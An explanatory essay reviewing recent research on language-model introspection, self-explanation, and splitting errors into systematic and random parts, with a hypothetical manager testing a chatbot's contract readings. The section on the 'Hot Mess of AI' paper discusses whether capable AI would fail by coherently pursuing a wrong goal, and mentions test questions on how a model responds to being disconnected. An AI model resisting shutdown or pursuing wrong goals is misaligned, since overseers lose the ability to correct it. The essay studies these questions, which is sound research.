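Lindsey also tested whether models can detect changes to their hidden states. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought", then added the pattern for one of 50 random words to its hidden states. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named the word in about 20% of trials. Without an injection, the released Claude models never reported one in 100 trials. Opus 4.1 often reported the injection before writing anything related to the word, so in those cases it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text. But when the prompt asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 trials suggested such awareness. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable.

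Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that a model could pass this test by noticing that something is odd, without recognising that anyone has altered its hidden states. They added trials in which they left the hidden states unaltered and used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had broadly reproduced Lindsey's result, but they also reported injections in many of these trials. Even when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models couldn't reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from altered hidden states. Singh and colleagues could not test Claude this way, because only Anthropic can alter its hidden states. They conclude that the existing evidence is insufficient to show introspection, without claiming that models lack it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*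 (2026) argues that models can detect an anomaly without knowing its content.

The evidence on whether models know their own behaviour is mixed too. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But Song and colleagues found that a model's judgments about grammar matched its own probabilities no better than other models' judgments did. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have special access to how they would behave, though success on one task doesn't readily carry over to another.

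Training can improve self-explanation considerably. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", then removed the hint and recorded whether the answer changed. They trained a copy of the model to predict whether the answer would change and, if so, to what. It was exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a Llama model trained on the same task and 8.9% for Qwen without training. Untrained Qwen probably scored so low partly because it had trouble with the required format. About half the answers did not change, so always predicting "no change" should have scored much higher.

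This advantage may come from having similar internals more than from being the same model. In another of their experiments, models learned to describe what activates particular features inside Llama 3.1 8B. Its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, described them as well as Llama 3.1 8B did, while the much larger Llama 3.1 70B did worse. Li and colleagues warn that people should check such explanations by other methods when the stakes are high. The training relied on such a method, because the researchers had to remove each hint to learn the correct explanation.

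### The prediction test

If an explanation describes how a model decides, it should help someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied this test to 18 models. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first will say about a patient who differs in one or two respects. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. If $A_{\text{without}}$ and $A_{\text{with}}$ are the predictor's accuracy in the two cases, the value of the explanation is

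$$\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 86% removes 6 of the 20 points of error, so its value is 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the values ranged from 11% to 37%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) ran a similar test in which both people and models made the predictions. Mayne and colleagues report that its results were also positive.

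A helpful explanation needn't come from self-knowledge, however, because any sensible account of an answer might help. The researchers therefore replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. These are averages for the top three models in each family:

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
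| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanation was better in every model family, but an outsider's provided about nine tenths of the benefit. Part of the remaining advantage may come from models having access to their own chains of thought, but that can't explain the advantage for the Gemma models, which don't write a chain of thought before answering.

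Some explanations misled the predictors. For 6% to 15% of them, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas like this one, with an average value of 6%, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes. Interpreting a contract, like resolving a moral dilemma, may depend on judgment that is hard to put into words.

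Inconsistency limits how well any explanation can help predict a model's answers. If a model answers the same question differently each time, even a predictor that knows its most likely answer will sometimes be wrong. Repeating the questions showed that such a predictor would score 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, while predictors using the models' actual explanations scored about 35%. Randomness accounted for roughly a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and a seventh of Gemma's. The rest came from explanations that left out or misdescribed what mattered, or from predictors that failed to use them well.

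The manager can apply the same test. If the chatbot's explanation is that it loses track of the annex in a long document, the manager can paste only clause 14 and the annex into ten new conversations and see whether the answers agree. Agreement would support the explanation, but anyone who knew that long inputs cause problems could have suggested the same one. To show special knowledge of itself, the chatbot would have to predict which other contracts will lead it to give conflicting answers, and do so better than a different chatbot that has seen the same ten replies.

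## What evidence would separate the explanations

The chatbot's own account isn't enough to establish why its replies about clause 14 disagree, so the manager has to change something and see how the replies change. This separates the explanations only if they predict different results for that change.

### Six changes and their predicted results

The table supposes that the correct reading of clause 14 depends on the annex.

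| Change | If token limits are the cause | If the training objective is the cause | If skewed data is the cause | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add irrelevant text to the contract | More errors, with a jump where text gets cut off | Little change | Little change | The extra text may distract the model |
| Raise the reasoning budget | Fewer errors | Little change if training taught the model to stop early | Little change, unless reasoning overcomes the common pattern | More room for checking; the model may not use the budget |
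| Change the reward, keep the data | Little change | Errors shift towards whatever the new reward favours | Little change | The model may also reason for longer or shorter |
| Change the data, keep the reward | Little change | Little change | Fewer errors on the kinds of case added | New examples may also teach checking |
| Repeat at fixed settings | The same error if the annex is always missing; mixed replies if only some chains run out of room | Mixed replies where the model guesses; one reply where raters favoured it | Mostly the common answer | Sampling, numerical noise, changes in the service |
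| Reword the question | Little change at equal length | Answers follow the user's apparent wishes | Fewer errors with common wordings | The new wording may change the meaning |

A prediction of little change is often the easiest to refute. For example, if a new reward halves the errors while every token limit stays the same, token limits can't explain the errors that disappeared, unless the model also began to reason for longer.

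Adding text to a prompt is not a clean test of token limits, because post-training can also make a model neglect long passages. In *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026) followed four open models with 1 to 8 billion weights through post-training. Supervised fine-tuning made all four more likely to rely on a passage if it was short, fluent and worded like the question. So if a chatbot overlooks the annex in a longer contract, the cause may be its post-training rather than a token limit.

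The reasoning budget has a simpler problem, which is that the model may not reason for as long as the experimenter asked. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models 30 management decisions designed to reveal cognitive biases, and recorded how many reasoning tokens the models used on average at each requested limit:

| Model | Limit 0 | Limit 1,024 | Limit 4,096 | Limit 8,192 |
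|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 (reasoning version) | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Bias did not reliably fall with more reasoning in any of the four models, but this is weak evidence about longer reasoning because the limits had little effect on how much most of the models reasoned. For GPT-5.1, the three higher limits were the same setting, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often did not follow the limit. Only Claude's reasoning length changed much with the limit, and it stayed well below the larger ones. These decisions also need few steps, unlike tracing a restriction through an annex.

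Even when a model uses a larger budget, it may spend the extra tokens on checking its first answer. An experimenter can test this by marking where each chain of thought first reaches an answer, as Kang and colleagues did, and seeing whether those first answers improve or only the final ones.

Changing the reward while keeping the data fixed is hard because, in reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts. Even if the problems stay the same, a new reward soon changes the solutions the model writes and learns from.

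The effect of the training data is easier to isolate. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes small models trained on equal amounts of correct and incorrect material. When all the errors followed one false rule, the models favoured the correct answer over a wrong one in 47% of comparisons, about the rate expected by chance. With ten different false rules, the figure rose to 90%, so the kind of error in the data evidently mattered. But the models did not become more likely to write the correct answer. Its share of the combined probability of the correct answer and all possible wrong answers was 48% with one false rule and 39% with ten.

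### Systematic and random error

Repeating a question also lets an experimenter split a model's error into a systematic part and a random part. Score each reply 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $p$ be the chance that it is right. The average squared distance from a perfect score is $1-p$, and it splits as follows:

$$\underbrace{1-p}_{\text{error}} \;=\; \underbrace{(1-p)^2}_{\text{systematic part}} \;+\; \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{random part}}$$

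Statisticians call the systematic part squared bias and the random part variance. (Bias here means any consistent error, whatever its cause, so it isn't the same thing as data bias.)

If the correct answer about clause 14 is yes, the chatbot's 30% error rate consists of 9 points of systematic error and 21 of random error. If the correct answer is no, its error rate is 70%, of which 49 points are systematic. The random part is 21 points either way, so the manager can estimate it from the replies alone. To estimate the systematic part, the manager has to know the correct answer.

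For a set of questions with chances $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_N$ of being right, the random share of the error is

$$\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)+\dots+p_N(1-p_N)}{(1-p_1)+(1-p_2)+\dots+(1-p_N)}$$

The random share is the chance that, after a randomly chosen wrong reply, the model gets the same question right when asked again. It is 90% for a model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, and zero for a model that always gets the same 90% of questions right and the other 10% wrong.

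The random share of the error can rise even when replies vary no more than before. Suppose a model always fails 10 questions out of 100, gets another 20 right half the time, and always answers the other 70 correctly. Its error is 20%, of which a quarter is random. If a new version learns to answer the 10 questions it always failed and nothing else changes, the error falls to 10% and the random share doubles to one half. Experimenters should therefore report both parts of the error as well as the random share.

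### The Hot Mess of AI

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of split to study whether more capable AI systems will tend to fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. It calls the random share of the error "error-incoherence".

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks included MMLU; GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions; and SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs real software and automatic tests check the result. Another set of questions covered AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to each question.

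On the multiple-choice tests, the leading models gave a probability for each option. The main results use a version of the split based on KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Squared differences gave similar results.

When the researchers grouped questions by a model's average reasoning length, the random share of error was larger in the groups with longer reasoning. It was also larger for agents that took more actions. Models were less accurate on those questions too, so length was partly a proxy for difficulty. On SWE-bench, lower accuracy doesn't by itself explain the increase, because on any single test a lower chance of success means a smaller random share.

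To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer group at the median length. Average accuracy was similar in the two groups, but errors in the longer group were considerably more random.

Raising the reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced the random share of error for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers set the budgets, but they did not choose which attempts ran long. An attempt may run long because the model is wavering between answers, and the wavering would then cause both the length and the random errors. The budget experiment gives little reason to think that extra reasoning itself makes errors more random.

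Averaging $E$ attempts by o4-mini on GPQA reduced the random error to about $1/E$ of a single attempt's and left the systematic error unchanged, as theory predicts.

Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on MMLU at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their errors were also less random than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, the random share of errors stayed level or rose with model size, although the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3's random share did not rise on hard MMLU questions.

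Hägele and colleagues also trained tiny models, with 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, systematic error fell faster than random error, so the random share of the error increased. In the paper's survey, one group ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

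### Criticisms of the paper

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique by RobertM, argues that the paper's measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent, while an extremely capable model with very little error could count as very incoherent if that error was mostly random. The critique also says that the paper's summary emphasised the few results in which larger models were less coherent, and that nothing in the experiments justifies conclusions about superintelligent AI.

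A first reply from the paper's side agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. In a longer reply under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers apologised for a hastily written blog post but defended the paper, saying that two of its three main comparisons, the survey and the tiny imitation models, show a clear rise with intelligence. The third, on actual language models answering questions, is mixed, so RobertM has the stronger argument here. Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship with intelligence as inconsistent in their summary of the work, and call the link with longer tasks their most robust finding.

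*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* also challenges the interpretation of that link, though it does not dispute the correlation. For many questions, a short plausible argument can support only one or two of the options, while a long one can support several. Longer attempts would then spread over more answers because of the questions, whichever model was answering. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out.

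Two details of the method also affect what counts as random error. For GPQA and MMLU, each question came with ten different sets of worked examples, so the random error includes variation from the prompt as well as from sampling. On SWE-bench, an agent that reached 250 messages or one hour was scored as if it had changed nothing. If long tasks hit that limit on some runs but not others, the limit would add to their random error.

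### Why the split narrows the causes without identifying one

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can rule out some explanations. If it gives the same wrong answer 30 times at an ordinary temperature, neither sampling nor rounding is likely to be the cause. If asking again corrects most errors, the model can't simply have learned a false rule that it always applies.

Each of the three explanations can account for both systematic and random errors. A chat product that always drops the annex causes systematic error, while an output limit that cuts off only some chains of thought before they reach the annex causes random error. Training objectives and skewed data can also produce either the same wrong answer every time or a near tie between answers that sampling decides.

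*the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes experiments to distinguish three ways an agent can fail. It may lose track of information it has read, fail to look for information it needs, or weigh the information wrongly. One experiment repeats the relevant information just before the decision, and another gives the agent a way to ask for more. Errors that remain after both changes would come from bad judgment. The manager could try the first by pasting the annex again directly above the question. If all ten replies then change to no, the chatbot could interpret the annex but wasn't using it. The post predicts that lost information explains most of the random error, but reports no test.

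### Crossing pretrained models with post-training data

Finding out whether pretraining or finetuning causes an error requires changing one while holding the other fixed. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* for cognitive biases such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts an estimate towards it. For example, a model might allocate more of a budget after a question that mentions 74%.

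The experiment used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the two sets of instruction examples that developers had originally used to fine-tune them, Tulu-2 and Flan. Comparing the models as released would not show whether a difference came from pretraining or from the examples, because both differ. Itzhak and colleagues therefore trained each model on each set:

| | Tulu-2 examples | Flan examples |
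|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | Original pairing | Swapped |
| T5-11B | Swapped | Original pairing |

The researchers repeated every combination with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. This shows how much models with the same pretraining and the same examples can differ by chance. They then scored each finished model on 32 biases and compared the whole pattern of scores.

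Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning examples did. The silhouette score, which measures how well a grouping fits, is near 1 when the groups are tight and far apart and near 0 when they overlap. It was 0.104 when the models were grouped by pretraining, 0.028 by fine-tuning examples, and 0.014 at random. The researchers had chosen two of the biases because the original fine-tuned models leaned in opposite directions on them. After the fine-tuning examples were swapped, most models built on OLMo still leaned one way and most models built on T5 still leaned the other.

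This design supports a causal claim because the researchers themselves decided which model learned from which examples. Swapping the examples mostly did not swap the models' patterns of biases, though it should have if the examples determined those patterns.

However, models group only loosely even by pretraining, which mattered more than the examples. By the paper's average distances, models with different pretraining were about 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining. The corresponding figure for the examples was 4%. Most of the differences between models came from neither factor alone.

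The experiment also can't show which aspect of pretraining mattered, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in their pretraining data. Song and colleagues cite the study as evidence that models inherit biases from pretraining data, which is a stronger claim than the design supports. Llama 2 and Mistral models that others had fine-tuned on two sets of examples showed the same pattern, so the result does not depend on one pair of models. But those models also differ from each other in more than one way.

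Itzhak and colleagues also had to limit their training. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of all the original ones, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. A full round of fine-tuning might have changed the biases more. Their own training didn't include preference training or reinforcement learning, so the study provides little evidence about rewards. They also measured consistent shifts in judgment, which are a different problem from giving conflicting answers to the same question.

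### Following a model through its training stages

Several studies from 2026 include the later stages. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) combined repetition with rewording. They asked models to make each of 4,442 arbitrary choices, such as naming a random popular butterfly, 30 times in the same words and once in each of 30 everyday scenarios. They called a preference deep if the model kept returning to one answer in both conditions, and shallow if the answer was common only with the original wording.

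Olmo-3-7B is useful for such work because its developers released the model at each stage. The figures show the share of questions with each kind of preference:

| Stage | Deep | Shallow |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After preference training and reinforcement learning | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Most deep preferences were there from the start, while shallow ones multiplied during post-training. This fits the finding of Itzhak and colleagues that pretraining has the stronger influence on stable biases. It also suggests that post-training may cause much of the sensitivity to wording. Part of the increase in shallow preferences could come from answers being less varied after post-training, because any model that concentrates on fewer answers will pass the threshold more often.

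Vo and colleagues also conclude that deep preferences are harder to remove, but their results support this only in part. Further fine-tuning on varied answers removed about 42% of the deep preferences and 41% of the shallow ones. The drop in percentage points was smaller for deep preferences (4.5 against 10.3) because there were far fewer of them to begin with. Rewriting the instructions did work less well on deep preferences, removing 15% of them and 23% of the shallow ones. None of these preferences is an error, since no butterfly is the right answer, and similar tests on contracts or diagnoses, where an answer can be wrong, could turn out differently.

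The effect of preference training seems to depend on its data. Wangsajaya and colleagues found that preference training undid the habits from supervised fine-tuning in a small Llama model, but strengthened a larger one's reliance on passages worded like the question. The larger model had learned from different preference data, in which the preferred replies resembled the question more closely than the rejected ones. The difference in data is a plausible explanation, but the models also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the data's effect.

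Reinforcement learning may make models more sensitive to hints in the prompt. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) compares models before and after their final stage of reinforcement learning, including versions of OLMo 2 with up to 32 billion weights. Hints had more influence afterwards in 12 of 13 tests. Wangsajaya and colleagues, by contrast, found that this stage mostly preserved the effects of preference training, but they measured reliance on passages rather than hints.

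*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) reports finer-grained measurements, taken at 741 points in training, 504 of them during pretraining. Such studies can show when a tendency appears, but not necessarily why, because developers usually change the examples, the objective and the training settings between stages. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) therefore warns that comparisons of released stages are observational and don't isolate the effect of an objective.

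The same paper shows that a model's answers can get worse without the model losing information. During 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code, one model's accuracy at recalling items from its context fell from 59% to 51%, while a probe of its hidden states showed no clear decline. The model apparently still had the information but used it less well. A chatbot that gets worse at applying annexes after training could have the same problem.

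### A two-by-two experiment on clause 14

The manager could test both token limits and skewed data by crossing them, as Itzhak and colleagues crossed models with examples. Half the contracts would contain a common kind of termination clause and half a rare kind. The chatbot would read every contract with a short reasoning budget and with an ample one, using a new conversation each time. A lawyer would decide the correct readings beforehand.

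These are three possible results. All the numbers are invented and show the share of wrong replies:

| Invented result | Common clause, short budget | Common clause, ample budget | Rare clause, short budget | Rare clause, ample budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the budget matters | 30% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Only rarity matters | 10% | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| The two combine | 10% | 5% | 50% | 20% |

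In the last row, an ample budget reduces errors by 5 points on common clauses and 30 points on rare ones. The average of these, 17.5 points, is the main effect of the budget. The main effect of rarity, worked out the same way, is the average of 40 and 15, or 27.5 points. The interaction is the difference between the budget's two effects:

$$(50-20)-(10-5) = 25 \text{ points}$$

An interaction this large would mean that neither the budget nor the data alone explains the results for the rare clauses. One reading is that the data make "yes" the chatbot's default answer, and it needs a large enough budget to reason its way to a different one. The default is usually right for common clauses, so a short budget does little harm there.

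The size of an interaction also depends on whether effects are measured in points or as ratios. The ample budget cuts errors by 50% on common clauses and by 60% on rare ones, so the two effects look nearly the same as ratios. The manager should look at all four numbers before drawing conclusions from the 25 points.

Chance could easily produce a misleading pattern. With 20 different contracts in each of the four groups and one reply per contract, the standard error of the interaction would be about 17 points, so an interaction of 25 points would be weak evidence. With 100 contracts per group, the standard error would be about 7 points. Using the same contracts at both budgets should reduce it further. Asking about the same few contracts many times would not help much, because those contracts might be unusual.

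Repeated replies still help separate random error from systematic error. The 20% error for rare clauses with an ample budget could mean that the chatbot misreads the same fifth of contracts every time, or that it has a one-in-five chance of misreading each contract. In the first case, the random share is zero and asking again doesn't help. In the second, the random share is 80% and a majority vote would remove most of the errors.

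Rare clauses may be longer or harder to interpret, which would confound the results, so the manager should match them with common clauses of similar length and complexity. An ample budget also allows more checking, but the chatbot may not use it all, so the manager should record how many tokens it uses. The experiment doesn't test the effect of the training objective. That would require running the same contracts through two versions of a model that differ only in how training rewarded them.

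### What outsiders cannot test

A customer of a commercial chatbot can add text, repeat or reword questions, and often request more reasoning. But the customer can't hold the service constant or find out how common a type of clause was in the training data, and has to trust the provider's count of reasoning tokens.

Researchers with access to a model's weights can also control numerical noise, examine hidden states, and continue training with a different reward or different examples. But because pretraining has already shaped the model, further training can show that a new reward removes an error without showing that the old reward caused it.

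Tracing an error to its origin also requires the training data, and even that may not be enough. Vo and colleagues searched Olmo-3-7B's fine-tuning data for the sources of 1,590 preferences. For most, they found no single example that explained the preference, and they think the causes are probably spread over many examples. The most direct experiment would be to pretrain the same model again on different data, but Itzhak and colleagues considered this too expensive even for models with 7 to 11 billion weights.

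Only the companies that train the leading commercial models can change the reward or the training data and compare the results. Everyone else has to extrapolate from small open models. The manager can find out whether the chatbot needs a larger budget or a second copy of the annex, but cannot test whether its tendency to answer yes came from raters or from contracts in its training data.
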